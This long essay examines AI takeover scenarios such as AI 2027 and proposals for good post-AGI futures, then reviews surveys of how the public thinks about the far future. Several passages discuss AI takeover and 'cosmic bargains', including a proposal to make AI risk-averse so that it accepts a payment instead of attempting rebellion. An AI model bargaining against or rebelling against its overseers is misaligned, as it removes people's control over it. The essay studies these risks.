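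Hanson's method has an advantage over a plot, because his argument about wages depends on cheap copying and competition, not on which company builds the first em or who is president at the time. The argument would also apply to other kinds of AI that could do human work. His claims about em families and friendships, however, rely on ems having human minds, so they are much less relevant to systems like those of 2026, which engineers train on text instead of copying from a brain. The economic conclusions also depend on the political assumption that no government or cartel keeps wages high by limiting copying.

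### The arithmetic of long stories

A scenario with many steps is less likely than any one of its steps. If it has ten steps, each 80% likely given the ones before it, the whole scenario has a probability of 0.8¹⁰, or about 11%. If each step is 90% likely, the probability is about 35%. The average step would have to be about 93% likely for a ten-step scenario to be as likely as not, and *AI 2027* has far more than ten steps.

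Readers tend to find a story more likely when it has more detail, because detail makes it easier to imagine. In 1982 the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman tested this on professional forecasters. One group judged the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. Another judged the chance that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and that relations would be suspended. An invasion and a suspension together can't be more likely than a suspension, with or without an invasion. Yet the typical estimate was 0.47% for both events and 0.14% for the suspension alone.

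Critics can misuse this arithmetic too, by treating the low probability of *AI 2027*'s full plot as an estimate of the risk of takeover. Even if the scenario has almost no chance of coming true as written, its endpoint could still be likely, because many other routes lead to it. Twenty different stories with a 2% chance each would make their shared ending 40% likely, provided that no two could happen together. The low probability of the full plot is still a reason not to plan around its details.

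A scenario made up of the likeliest next steps will usually run too fast, because a step can run late by more than it can finish early. Suppose a scenario has ten steps, each with a 60% chance of taking two months and a 40% chance of taking six. If the writer always chooses the likelier duration, the story lasts 20 months. The average total is 36 months, and the chance that all ten steps take two months is only 0.6%.

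### When every future seems likely

People who write several scenarios to avoid overconfidence in one can end up overestimating how likely the scenarios are. In *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), Philip Tetlock asked specialists to work through detailed ways in which events might turn out, such as how Canada might break up or stay together. Afterwards, the probabilities they gave to mutually exclusive outcomes added up to more than one, which is impossible. The effect was strongest among those he called "foxes", who draw on many ideas instead of one big theory. Foxes had otherwise been the better forecasters, but they were good at imagining how things could happen, and each possibility they imagined came to seem more likely.

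Suppose a specialist starts by giving Quebec a 30% chance of leaving Canada. She then imagines three ways it could leave, which seem 20% likely each, and three ways it could stay, which seem 25% likely each. These add up to 60% for leaving and 75% for staying, or 135% altogether. If she scales them down to total 100%, the chance of leaving becomes 44%, up from 30%, although she has learned nothing new about Quebec.

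Someone who reads five vivid accounts of an AI takeover and none of an AI slump may overestimate the chance of a takeover, with no sum of probabilities to reveal the error. One precaution is to write down a probability for each broad outcome before reading any stories, and to change it only for a reason that would also persuade someone who hadn't read them. Reading scenarios by independent writers might also help, but scenario writers often know one another's work. The Centre for Future Generations had an independent group of experts review its scenarios and gathered informal feedback from other projects, including *AI 2027*.

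### What detail is good for

The best reason to write scenarios is that people who never write one still have one in mind. Shell's managers expected cheap oil to continue, but didn't think of this as a scenario. When Wack's team wrote it out, they found that it needed three miracles. If these were independent and each had a 10% chance, the future they all considered normal had a one-in-a-thousand chance. The same exercise is worth trying on the expectation that AI will transform science while elections, armies and property law stay much as they are.

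Detail also gives critics something to check, whereas a claim like "one company may pull ahead" can hardly be wrong. *AI 2027* put its fictional company three to nine months ahead of its American rivals, and ten months after publication its team judged the real lead to be two months at most. The error matters for policy because a company can pause for safety tests and stay in front with a nine-month lead but not with a two-week one. Readers who reject the story can say which step they reject, which is more useful than disagreeing about whether AI is dangerous.

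These benefits go to readers who treat a scenario as a set of claims to test. Someone who remembers only the plot may end up more confident in it than its writers were.

### Where the stories stop

Few of these scenarios reach the long run. The British and OECD sets end in 2030. So does *AI 2027*, which offers two possible endpoints for a world with AGI, according to Observer's *Revisiting the AGI Timeline* (2026). *AI 2040*, the next scenario from the same team, the AI Futures Project, is a recommendation rather than a prediction. In it, the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. In the meantime, according to *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending*, the economy roughly doubles every year, and by the mid-2030s only 8% of Americans do paid work. Even this much longer scenario ends soon after superintelligence arrives.

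Hanson begins roughly where the others end, but he thinks the age of ems might last only a year or two before something else replaces it. To an em running a thousand times faster than a human, two years would feel like two thousand, but in calendar time his detailed account covers a shorter period than the British one.

Scenario writers have good reasons to stop early. Each added step makes the whole story less likely, and once AI systems are making most of the decisions, the author has to guess what minds far more capable than her own would do. But stopping there may distort the choice of endings. Extinction and permanent rule by a few people are natural endings because little else can change after them. A story that ended in 2030 with forty free countries sharing the technology would leave readers wondering whether the arrangement lasted.

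## Working backward from a good outcome

In backcasting, a planner chooses an outcome, asks what would have to be true just before it, and repeats the question until she reaches something people could do now. The Canadian researcher John Robinson named the method in 1982, when energy forecasters mostly extended past trends in demand. He wanted planners to choose an energy system they thought desirable and then find out whether any set of policies led to it, which can be useful to know even if none does.

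MacAskill described working backward in this way for AI in an interview with 80,000 Hours, a charity that gives careers advice. He pictures a world after AGI that people would feel really good about, then asks how humanity could miss it. For example, if many countries are to share the resources of the solar system, they must first agree on how to divide them, and no country can be strong enough to ignore the agreement. Before that, they must negotiate while each still has something to offer the others. The deadline is therefore when one country pulls so far ahead that it loses interest in a deal, which could come decades before anyone mines an asteroid.

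The hard part is choosing the outcome. *Mapping Positive Visions of Post-AGI Futures*, a 2026 survey of proposals on the Effective Altruism Forum, observes that people agree more easily about disaster than about flourishing, since nearly every value system condemns extinction and mass suffering. But a planner can't work backward from "no catastrophe", because too many different worlds fit that description. They include a federation of free countries and, on some readings, a permanent oligarchy that keeps its subjects comfortable.

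### More than survival

MacAskill (2025), in *Introducing Better Futures*, the first of a series of essays, turns this complaint into a calculation. The expected value of the future is roughly

EV = *S* × *F*

where *S* is the chance that humanity avoids catastrophes this century that would leave the future with almost no value, such as extinction or permanent disempowerment. *F* is the expected value of the future if it does avoid them, on a scale where extinction is 0 and the best feasible future is 1.

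MacAskill's estimates are close to 0.8 for *S* and 0.1 for *F*, which gives a product of 0.08. Removing all risk to survival would raise the product to 0.10, a gain of 0.02. Raising *F* alone to 1 would bring it to 0.80, a gain of 0.72, or 36 times as much. Even raising *F* from 0.1 to 0.125 would do as much good as removing all risk to survival.

The ratio of the two gains is *S*(1 − *F*) / *F*(1 − *S*), so improving the future is the larger problem whenever *S* is greater than *F*. If *S* is 0.95 and *F* is 0.05, the ratio is 361. If someone thinks AI takeover is 90% likely, but that a surviving civilisation would achieve 80% of what it could (*S* = 0.1, *F* = 0.8), the ratio is 1/36, and survival is the larger problem on those estimates.

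These ratios compare the sizes of two problems, but a large problem may be one that nobody can do much about. MacAskill calls this the strongest argument against his view, and claims only that the two kinds of work are of broadly similar priority. If a research programme removed 1% of the risk to survival, it would gain 0.0002, and a rival programme would have to close about 0.03% of the gap in *F* to match it. MacAskill adds that a world that needs rescuing from extinction is probably badly coordinated, so its future is likely to be worse than average. If the rescued worlds had an *F* of 0.05, removing all the risk would gain only 0.01.

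A future worth 0.1 could still be far better than the present, since, as a contribution to *Better Futures discussion thread with Fin Moorhouse* points out, even a world with a tiny fraction of the value of the best one could be. In these essays, one future is twice as good as another if a coin toss between the better one and extinction is exactly as good as getting the other for certain. So an 11% chance of the best feasible future, with extinction otherwise, is better than getting a future worth 0.1 for certain. Few people would take that gamble on everyone's behalf. Those who refuse should either give the guaranteed future a higher value or doubt that expected value is the right way to choose between such risks.

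### One flaw in a good society

In *No Easy Eutopia* (2025), Moorhouse and MacAskill defend the low estimate of *F*. They imagine a "common-sense utopia" of a hundred billion people, all wonderfully happy and free to do almost anything that doesn't harm others. War has ended, Earth is a natural paradise and animals suffer very little. They call a future "mostly great" if it has at least half the value of the best feasible one, and a "eutopia" if it has at least 90%. They doubt that the common-sense utopia would even be mostly great.

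Their reason is that one mistake, perhaps unnoticed by any of the inhabitants, could destroy most of the future's value. Philosophers disagree about whether a life goes well because of its experiences, because the person gets what she wants, or because it contains things like knowledge and friendship. Today the disagreement hardly matters in practice, since money, health and education help on all three theories. A civilisation that could design minds would have to choose between the theories. It might fill the galaxy with "happiness machines" that feel bliss but know nothing and have no friends. That would be close to worthless if friendship and knowledge matter, but if only experience matters, a civilisation of scholars and friends would waste nearly all its resources.

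Moorhouse and MacAskill point out that, by most people's moral standards, serious moral failure is also normal. A socialist and a religious conservative would describe the present world very differently, but both would say it falls far short of what it could be.

To show how this could happen, they offer a toy model in which the value of the future is the product of several independent factors, each equally likely to score anything from 0 to 1. With five factors, each averages 0.5, but the value of the future averages only about 0.03. A future better than three-quarters of the others is worth 0.034, and one better than 99.9% of them is worth 0.48. A society that scores 0.9 on four factors and 0.1 on the fifth is worth about 0.07, much as chronic pain can ruin a life that is otherwise going well.

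The target is narrow here because the factors are multiplied. If they were averaged, the same society would have a value of 0.74. Neither multiplying nor averaging seems right for every case. A happy world of near-identical people has plausibly lost some value, though perhaps not nine-tenths of it.

The result also depends on the assumption that the factors are independent. A society that is good at noticing its mistakes would probably do well on several of them at once. If all five always had the same score, the average value would be one-sixth, more than five times the average under independence. Good institutions would then look more promising than they do in the original model.

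### Theories of value with a ceiling

If value rises in proportion to the resources people use well, only a narrow range of futures can come close to the best possible one. Moorhouse and MacAskill count 20 billion galaxies that civilisation could affect, so an ideal society that stayed in the Milky Way would achieve one part in 20 billion of what was possible. Civilisation would also have to use the resources of those galaxies in almost exactly the right way, because the two expect the best uses to be far better than the rest.

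A natural reply is that value has a ceiling, so after enough good lives, further ones add very little. Moorhouse and MacAskill answer that this depends on whether the ceiling applies to the whole universe or only to what humanity adds. If it applies to the whole universe, which may contain vast numbers of alien civilisations, humanity's contribution is so small that value still rises almost in proportion to it. If it applies only to what humanity adds, the result depends on how the theory of value counts bad things.

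A theory that caps the value of good lives, and subtracts misery measured by the same formula, is very hard to satisfy. Suppose a common-sense utopia around one star has half the maximum possible value, and each further star's worth of good lives closes half the remaining gap. Then *x* stars' worth of good lives has a value of 1 − 2^(−*x*). A civilisation spread over billions of galaxies would score almost 1 if it contained no misery, but only about 0.5 with one star's worth of misery and 0.25 with two.

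On another theory, we subtract the misery from the good before applying the ceiling. The miserable star then hardly matters, and a great future is easy to reach. But the theory also implies, implausibly, that a future would be mostly great if it contained a million galaxies of happiness, exactly balanced by a million galaxies of misery, plus one common-sense utopia.

The case against the first theory is incomplete, because the theory is hard to satisfy only if civilisation spreads through the universe and takes some misery with it. By the same formula, a civilisation with ten stars' worth of good lives and a tenth of a star's worth of misery scores 0.93, which is a eutopia. Moorhouse and MacAskill think widespread settlement is likely, but someone who accepts the theory could conclude that people should settle fewer stars. Moorhouse and MacAskill could reply that misery counts for more than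 happiness. If it counted ten times as much, the ten-star civilisation would score only 0.33.

People who are unsure which theory is right need some way to combine them. In an example from Moorhouse and MacAskill, someone has equal confidence in three theories. The common-sense utopia is worth 0.0001 on one theory, which has no ceiling, and 0.8 on the other two, which have ceilings. The average is about 0.53, so the common-sense utopia counts as mostly great. But that average assumes that the difference in value between extinction and the best future is the same on all three theories, which Moorhouse and MacAskill consider arbitrary.

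They compare two policies to show how much depends on the method.

| Policy | Eutopia | Common-sense utopia | Extinction | Dystopia |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 5% | 90% | 5% | 0% |
| Bold | 70% | 0% | 20% | 10% |

The simple average strongly favours the cautious policy. Of the two methods that Moorhouse and MacAskill find more plausible, one narrowly favours caution and the other strongly favours the bold policy. Whether to accept a 20% risk of extinction would therefore depend on a technical choice that philosophers haven't settled. That is a good reason not to base such a policy on any of these methods.

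### Whether anyone can steer

People can still hit a narrow target if they aim at it. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise*, the third essay in the series, gives the example of powered flight. Very few ways of shaping metal produce a flying machine, but aircraft are common because engineers set out to build them. The comparison is weaker than it seems, because engineers could see whether an aircraft flew, while people in a badly flawed future might be perfectly content, especially if they had designed their own preferences.

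Trade could help even if most people never aim at the best future. *Mapping Positive Visions of Post-AGI Futures* describes a proposal called "stratified utopia", in which people who care about family life and sacred places get Earth and its surroundings, while those who want as much value as possible get the distant galaxies. Each side could get about 99% of what it wants. The arrangement fails if some group wants everything. A group could also demand concessions by threatening to create things that others hate.

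Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* (2025), also by MacAskill, lists things people could do now, with the warning that many may turn out to be misguided or even harmful. Some would steer towards a particular result. Others would keep options open, for example by having major new laws and institutions expire unless they are renewed. Thomas Jefferson told James Madison that every constitution should lapse after 19 years, which is about how long constitutions have lasted on average. The founders of Intelsat, the first global satellite network, began with interim agreements. They started negotiating permanent ones five years later, which came into force four years after that. Knowing that the first terms were temporary helped persuade other countries to join the United States in the network.

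Steering requires a view about which results are better, for example about what values to give AI systems besides obedience, so the worry about cluelessness applies to it more strongly than to keeping options open. But measures that keep options open can work against each other. A long lead in AI would let one country slow down at the dangerous moment, but it would also put that country in a good position to rule everyone else.

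Even someone who accepts that the target is narrow may doubt that people should aim at it. The political philosopher Gerald Gaus argued in *The Tyranny of the Ideal* (2016) that people understand societies like their own much better than distant ideals, and may have to give up nearby improvements to pursue an ideal they have misjudged. For example, on MacAskill's scale, a policy with a 5% chance of the best future, and a result worth 0.05 otherwise, has an expected value of just under 0.10. A modest reform that reliably led to 0.12 would be better.

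### Utopia, protopia and viatopia

Forethought's *What sort of post-superintelligence society should we aim for?*, also by MacAskill, distinguishes three attitudes. Utopians try to work out the ideal society and then aim for it. MacAskill thinks this has a bad record, even leaving aside the atrocities, because utopias from Plato's *Republic* onwards have tended to look dystopian to later readers. There is little reason to expect a utopia designed today to do better.

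In *The Open Society and Its Enemies* (1945), Popper proposed "piecemeal engineering" instead. He argued that reformers should tackle the most urgent evils one at a time and check the results, because if they rebuilt a whole society at once, they could not tell which change had caused which effect. The technology writer Kevin Kelly later used "protopia" for a society that gets a little better each year. MacAskill calls this general attitude "protopianism" and compares it to a climber who always steps uphill, and so reaches the top of the nearest hill but never crosses a valley to get to a higher one.

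MacAskill objects that the move to superintelligence will bring many huge problems at once, and that protopians have no way of ranking them, so they can't say, for instance, whether to speed up AI to cure diseases or slow it down to gain wisdom. Popper could answer that a serious risk of extinction is plainly the most urgent evil. A more serious problem for him is that piecemeal reform relies on correcting mistakes, which grand challenges may not allow. For example, a government can't try one division of the galaxy and then change it, as it could with a bad tax.

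MacAskill's third attitude is to aim for "viatopia", a halfway stage at which society is well placed to reach a near-best future, even if nobody yet knows what that future would be like. Similarly, lost hikers might climb to higher ground before they know which way to go. More exactly, a viatopia is a society whose expected value is at least 50% of that of a guaranteed best feasible outcome, defined as the outcome at the 99.99th percentile of how well things could go, judged from today. The probabilities are those that a highly intelligent and well-informed observer would assign. An "outcome" is a whole history, so the definition allows for the view that a good society loses its value if a dictator imposed it.

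On MacAskill's estimates, the world is now at 0.08 and would have to improve about sixfold to qualify. A society with a 60% chance of an outcome worth 0.9, and otherwise nothing, would qualify at 0.54. So would a society with even odds of the best feasible future or extinction, though it would not be a safe place to stop and think. MacAskill's other version, for moral views that don't quantify value, requires a very high chance of a near-best outcome and a very low chance of an astronomically bad one. This version rules out the society with even odds and seems closer to what he has in mind.

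Since nobody can measure the expected value of a society's future, a government would have to rely on indirect signs of it. Rawls used "primary goods" for things that rational people want whatever else they want, such as health and freedom of thought. MacAskill suggests that societies have primary goods too, including material abundance, scientific knowledge, the ability to avoid war and a very low risk of catastrophe. He would also keep many futures open and arrange public debate so that better arguments tend to win.

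A protopian could support almost everything on this list. Viatopia differs from protopianism only when the items conflict, for example when faster growth makes catastrophe more likely. MacAskill hasn't said how to weigh them, and he calls the list provisional.

He told 80,000 Hours that, although he is a moral philosopher, he has "no clue" what a good society of humans and trillions of AI beings would look like. He promised further essays on what viatopia might be in practice, but none was among the newest papers on Forethought's research page in late November 2026.

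Readers of the viatopia essay raised two good objections. One reader doubted that there is any "we" to choose a direction, since most people are unwilling or unable to have the discussion and the rest can't agree. Another asked why society should ever stop keeping its options open. If it eventually commits to what it believes is the best future, it may make the utopian's mistake with more confidence. MacAskill can answer that a society that never commits could miss some of the best futures, because people may have to choose those futures and then build them.

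### The long reflection

MacAskill and Ord earlier proposed a "long reflection", a safe and stable period in which people would work out what the most flourishing society is before committing to it. MacAskill now regards this as one possible form of viatopia. He also thinks it may not have to be long, because superintelligent systems could do much of the thinking. A shorter reflection would be much safer. With a 0.1% yearly risk of collapse, a thousand-year reflection would have a 37% chance of reaching its end, and a ten-year one a 99% chance.

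*Mapping Positive Visions of Post-AGI Futures* groups viatopia and the long reflection as "waypoint futures", one of its five overlapping clusters of visions. The idea behind waypoint futures is that people who don't know what is best should learn more before making permanent choices. This assumes that delay would do less harm than a mistake, and that reflection would make progress.

The weakest point of proposals for a long reflection is that, to make the world safe enough for one, people would first have to settle questions about world government, AI and perhaps space, which are the very questions they wanted to reflect on. Robin Hanson objected in 2021 that countless small choices add up to changes nobody can undo, so preventing such changes for centuries would take a very intrusive world government. That government might be unwilling to declare the reflection over.

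A rule against permanent decisions may also have to be permanent. One answer is to treat it like a constitution, which people can amend if enough of them agree. This removes the contradiction, but a rule strong enough to stop a ruler with superintelligent AI from abolishing it may also be hard for ordinary citizens to change, even when they have good reasons.

### Getting along without agreement

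Two of the other clusters are about living together without settling what is best. In the first, AI makes everyone so rich that cooperation is more attractive than conflict. Drexler calls his version "Paretotopia", after the economists' term for a change that benefits some people and harms nobody. Suppose the world economy grows a thousandfold, and a country with a fifth of it is considering war. War would give it a 90% chance of doubling its share and a 10% chance of falling back to today's wealth. The war is a good bet if the country values each extra dollar equally, but peace is slightly better if its satisfaction rises with the logarithm of its wealth.

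Cheap AI negotiators would also help countries and people find and enforce deals, and weapons that favour the defender would protect those who cooperate. The key assumption is that people care more about how much they have than about whether they have more than others. Growth can't give everyone high status or two religions sole possession of the same holy site. The weakest point is the period before the wealth arrives, when a country that expects the final shares to last has a strong reason to grab what it can.

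The second cluster is liberal pluralism. In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), Robert Nozick described a "meta-utopia" of many communities, each living by its own ideal. Nobody may impose an ideal on others. Anyone may leave, so a community that treats its members badly should lose them, and nobody has to decide which ideal is correct. This assumes that leaving remains a real option even when some communities have far more powerful AI than others.

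Stopping any community from trapping its members requires a powerful enforcer, but then no one can leave that enforcer's reach. In a paper for Forethought, Oscar Delaney and Mia Taylor propose such an enforcer for interstellar settlement. Every probe would carry a "nightwatchman", a superintelligence strong enough to overpower the colony it travels with. It would enforce a narrow universal code and copy itself into every probe the colony sent out. They acknowledge that identical nightwatchmen could all fail in the same way and that the system could cause lock-in.

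The code might also become broader, because a community could design digital minds that never want to leave, however badly it treats them. The nightwatchman would then have to control what kinds of mind people may create.

### Relying on stronger minds

The last two clusters depend more directly on AI systems. In "cosmic bargains", humanity accepts a limited part of the universe in return for survival, and its AI successors take the rest. The AI needs a reason to keep its word. People might have leverage because they can refuse to release it, or it might want a reputation for honesty among other powerful agents.

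The weakest point is trust, because people would have little reason to rely on an AI's promise unless they understood the AI well enough to know that it would keep it. With that understanding, they could probably build an AI that shared their goals and needed no bargain.

Striking a bargain with an AI is easier while it could still be defeated. In another Forethought paper, Elliott Thornley and MacAskill suggest training AI systems to be risk-averse, so that they would accept a modest payment instead of attempting a rebellion that might fail. If an AI valued resources in proportion to their square root and had a 10% chance of seizing them all, it would settle for just over 1% of them, whereas an AI that valued every unit equally would demand more than 10%. The plan requires developers to instil risk aversion in systems that they have failed to give the right goals. Risk aversion may be easier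 to instil than good values, but developers who fail at one are less likely to succeed at the other.

In the last group of proposals, an AI works out what people would want under better conditions. The best known is Eliezer Yudkowsky's "coherent extrapolated volition" (2004), in which the AI would work out what humanity would wish for if people knew more, thought faster and were more like the people they wished to be. It would act only where those wishes strongly agreed, but would need less agreement to veto something. If it found no agreement it should stop, and a human "last judge" could halt it before it did anything irreversible. In a decentralised version, each person has an AI agent that works out their considered wishes and bargains with everyone else's agents.

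The approach assumes that there are facts about what people would want after enough reflection, and that an AI can find them without shaping them. This is very hard to check. If an AI reports that you would give up your religion, your objections don't show that it is wrong, because it is supposed to correct your present views. The designers must also decide whose wishes count, and including animals or digital minds could change the result completely. The decentralised version gives any single system less power, but if everyone overlooks the same moral problem, their agents may bargain without addressing it.

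### What would be left for people to do

People could achieve any of these arrangements and still not know how to live in it. Bostrom explores this problem in *Deep Utopia* (2024), which imagines a "solved world" with mature technology and good government. Machines do all the useful work and make many hobbies pointless. Someone who runs to stay healthy could take a pill instead, and a parent might have to admit that a robot would raise the child better.

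Bostrom thinks such a world could easily provide pleasure and interesting experiences, but that purpose is harder to provide. People could set themselves artificial goals, as golfers do. A machine could put the ball in the hole more reliably, but using one would defeat the point of playing. People could also keep up traditions that have value only if humans take part. This is a reasonable answer for people who enjoy games, but it may not satisfy someone who wants to be needed, as a doctor is by her patients.

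What people should do now depends partly on what makes a life good. If pleasure is enough, humanity could agree to take a small share of the universe and let AI run the rest. If a good life includes making important decisions, that outcome would be a serious loss even if the AI were kind. Some people therefore want developers to build tools that help humans think instead of agents that act for them. Working backward from a future in which humans still make important decisions, they would have to change what companies build before everyone comes to depend on agents.

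### Steps that several visions share

Many disagreements about which future to aim for come from different beliefs about how the world works, so describing a more attractive utopia is unlikely to resolve them. For example, someone who expects attack to be much easier than defence will worry about a world with many independent powers and may reluctantly accept a single dominant one. Someone who thinks a capable enough mind could discover moral truth has more reason to trust an AI with the extrapolation.

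They may still agree on some early steps. *Mapping Positive Visions of Post-AGI Futures* recommends speeding up tools that help people to forecast, negotiate and check that others are keeping their promises. Paretotopia needs these tools to make deals easier to reach, a long reflection needs them to improve people's judgement, and pluralism needs them to settle disputes between communities. The tools would even help with a bargain with AI successors.

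This is probably the most useful result of working backward from several outcomes at once. But the same tools would also help a small group planning to seize power, because it too has to coordinate and make credible promises to its members. So who gets the tools first could matter as much as how soon they arrive.

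## How the public pictures the far future

Most of the people who design good outcomes for civilisation are philosophers, economists or AI researchers, but everyone else would have to live with the result too. People often complain that the public gives the subject no thought. This complaint can mean three different things, and the remedy depends on which is true. People may simply not think far ahead, in which case they might start if someone gave them a reason. They may be unable to, in which case they need others to represent them. Or nobody may ask them to, in which case they may already hold views that governments ignore.

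### How far ahead people look

In early 2004, three American researchers emailed a web survey to their contacts and to mailing lists, and asked everyone to pass it on. In all, 572 people from 24 countries completed it. *Cognitive representations of the future* (Tonn, Hemrick and Conrad, 2006) reports that, when asked how many years ahead the word "future" meant to them, participants gave an average answer of 15 years and a median of 10. They also rated how clearly they could imagine ten periods, from the coming year to more than 1,000 years ahead. Their ability to picture the future went "dark" at around 15 to 20 years.

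Tonn and Conrad (2007) acknowledge in *Thinking About the Future* that their sample doesn't represent any country's population. Three-quarters of the participants were American, and almost 45% had a postgraduate degree. On average, they wanted humanity to plan actively for most periods up to more than a century ahead, even though they could not picture that future.

The best-known American figure is that 53% of people rarely or never think about the world 30 years from now. It comes from the Institute for the Future's *Survey Finds Majority of Americans Don't Think about the Future* (2017), which reports an online poll of 2,818 adults in December 2016. The survey asked how often they thought about something that might happen, or that they might personally do, at least 30 years ahead. The survey's author, Jane McGonigal, writes in Slate's *Our Puny Human Brains Are Terrible at Thinking About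 the Future* (2017) that 32% never did and 21% did so less than once a year.

She also claims a margin of error of two percentage points. That would suit a random sample, but the institute recruited its participants through Facebook and Twitter. The institute also exaggerates in its press release by saying that the "vast majority" never think about the far future.

A few months later, Ipsos asked a weighted sample of 1,004 American adults almost the same question. The table compares the institute's results with those in *Plurality of Americans Are Unsure of How the Company They Work For* (Ipsos, 2017).

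| How often people think about the future | Institute for the Future | Ipsos |
|---|---|---|
| 10 years ahead: rarely or never | 36% | 40% |
| 10 years ahead: at least weekly | 29% | 22% |
| 30 years ahead: rarely or never | 53% | 71% |
| 30 years ahead: at least weekly | 17% | 11% |

The better sample therefore makes the public look less interested in the far future. Some of the gap may come from the answer options. Ipsos offered the answer "rarely", which someone who thinks about 2047 twice a year might well choose. The institute counted only people who thought about it less than once a year.

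Both surveys probably measure how people think about their own lives more than how they think about civilisation. In the institute's survey, 75% of older people rarely or never thought 30 years ahead, and many explained that they didn't expect to be alive, which suggests they had their own futures in mind rather than the world's. Having children or grandchildren made no significant difference.

People can think further ahead when asked about some subjects than about others. In *Does episodic future thinking differ when considering the future of the natural*, Milfont, Cuttance-Dunne and Ellis asked 212 American adults in 2024 how far ahead they think on a typical day. The most common answer was between one and five years. But seven of the 69 people asked about the future of the natural environment chose more than 30 years, compared with one of the 73 asked about the future in general and one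 of the 70 asked about work.

These numbers are small. The researchers also had two chatbots convert people's own words into years. For the same answers about the environment, one chatbot calculated an average of 30 years and the other 9.5, so at most the direction of the effect is reliable.

Dutch citizens surveyed by van der Duin, Lodder and Snijders in *Dutch doubts and desires* similarly said that they found the distant future hard to think about and spent little time on it. The claim that most people seldom look beyond a few decades is therefore well supported, at least in rich countries.

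### Concern without a picture

People say they care about a much longer period than they can imagine. Researchers writing for The Conversation (2026) report that Americans, on average, felt at least some moral concern for people up to 28 generations ahead, or about 700 years, but guessed that other people's concern would end after 21 generations. They also thought governments should consider people living about 17 generations ahead, but expected their fellow citizens to support only 13. A politician who shares this mistake will think long-term policies are less popular than they are.

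In a poll of 1,000 Australians reported in ANU Reporter's *Aussies want more forward thinking politics*, 97% said that today's policies should take future generations into account. Expressing concern in a survey commits people to nothing, so almost anyone could agree, including someone who would refuse to pay more tax to help future generations.

Law and Syropoulos (2025) cite research suggesting that human psychology may inherently limit people's ability to consider long-term welfare. They also describe the seventh-generation principle of the Haudenosaunee, or Iroquois, which holds that people should consider how each decision will affect the seventh generation to come, 175 years ahead if a generation is 25 years. If a society can make thinking that far ahead part of its ordinary ethics, the 20-year limit in the web survey may be due as much to habit as to innate psychology.

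When people do describe the future, they tend to expect better technology and a worse society. The Dutch participants were generally positive about science and technology but gloomier about society. In Pew Research Center's *Public Sees an America in Decline on Many Fronts* (2019), 56% of Americans were at least somewhat optimistic about their country's future. Yet majorities expected a weaker economy, less affordable health care and a wider gap between rich and poor by 2050.

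Few Americans would choose to live in the far future. In the summer of 2025, Pew Research Center asked 9,916 American adults when they would live if they could choose. Of these, 45% chose the past, 40% the present and 5% the next 50 years, which leaves at most 10% for any later time.

### Imagining kinder people

Some psychologists have studied whether the societies people imagine affect what they want now. *Collective futures* (Bain, Hornsey and colleagues, 2013) reports eight studies in which 595 participants imagined the year 2050 after a particular change. In one version society had limited climate change, in others it had legalised marijuana or relaxed abortion laws, and in several a religious group had gained power. Participants rated how this society would differ from today's in crime, inequality, education and technology, and in the character and values of its people.

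People who expected a social change to make others warmer and more moral were more willing to support it, for example by voting for a Muslim politician. Other predictions, such as more technology or less crime, were not consistently linked to people's present attitudes when the researchers took all the predictions into account together. Existing attitudes could also shape the predictions, since people who already support legal marijuana may more readily imagine that it would make everyone kinder. Each study had about 74 participants, probably too few to rule out weaker links between the other predictions and attitudes.

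Experiments on utopias are better evidence about cause and effect. In *Functions of Utopia* (Fernando, Burden and colleagues, 2018), participants asked to imagine an ideal society reported stronger intentions to change and criticise their own. A later review, *More Than Idyll Speculation* (Fernando, O'Brien and colleagues, 2019), adds that there was no sign of people using utopias as an escape. The order of thoughts also mattered. People who thought about present society before their utopia became less motivated to change society and more satisfied with it. Thinking about the present last probably makes people notice the obstacles to change, when they might otherwise become absorbed in the ideal.

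The content of the utopia mattered too. In further experiments, the same research group described to participants either a "Green" utopia, with sustainable technology and enough for everyone, or a "Sci-Fi" utopia, where advanced technology satisfied people's desires and made them prosperous. Participants who liked the Green utopia became more willing to work for social change and gave more to an environmental charity. The Sci-Fi utopia had no such effect, even on people who liked it.

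Fernando and colleagues suggest that people expect experts to advance technology anyway, and so see nothing for themselves to do. An environmental charity is an obvious cause for someone who has just imagined a green society, so the donation test favoured that vision. But the motivation result is still a problem for visions of AI-driven abundance, which look much more like the Sci-Fi utopia. People may find such a future attractive and still do nothing to bring it about or to influence who controls it.

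### Is extinction uniquely bad?

In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), Derek Parfit compared peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of people and a war that kills everyone. He thought most people would see a greater difference between peace and the first war than between the two wars. He believed the difference between the two wars was far greater, because only the second would end human history.

In 2019, Stefan Schubert, Lucius Caviola and Nadira Faber asked about 2,500 people in Britain and the United States to compare three outcomes: no catastrophe, a catastrophe that kills 80% of humanity, and extinction. Nearly everyone ranked extinction as the worst. But fewer than a quarter of the British participants in the basic version thought the difference between losing 80% of humanity and losing everyone was greater than the difference between losing no one and losing 80%. The rest did not find extinction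 uniquely bad in this sense.

The researchers gave other participants different versions:

- When the victims were zebras instead of people, more than four in ten found extinction uniquely bad.
- The share was similar when the catastrophe made people infertile without killing anyone.
- It rose to about half when the instructions told people to consider the long-term consequences, including that humanity would recover from the lesser catastrophe.
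- It reached about three-quarters when they also learned that humanity, if it survived, would go on to a very long future better than today's in every conceivable way.

The infertility version is especially revealing because it involves no mass deaths. The researchers concluded that people asked about a catastrophe think mostly about the victims, which keeps them from considering everyone who would never be born.

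With 8 billion people alive, the lesser catastrophe kills 6.4 billion and extinction kills another 1.6 billion. Counting future lives as much as present ones makes extinction uniquely bad if the survivors of the lesser catastrophe would have more than 4.8 billion descendants. A population of 1.6 billion growing by 1% a year, with births at 2% a year, would produce that many in about a century. Participants who gave the common answer were therefore either not thinking about those descendants or not counting their absence as a loss.

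Philosophers defend the second position, so the common answer is not necessarily a mistake. The jump from about half to three-quarters also shows that many people's judgement depends on how good they expect the future to be. MacAskill's estimates of the value of survival depend on this too. Participants who expected a grim 2050, as many Americans do, had a reason not to see the loss of the future as the main tragedy.

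The experiment is strong evidence that people's unprompted judgements reflect what a question brings to mind, and are a poor guide to what they would think after considering the consequences. The prompted answers are not necessarily their true views either, because the last version told people that the future would be wonderful, and nobody knows whether it will be.

### A priority, but not the highest

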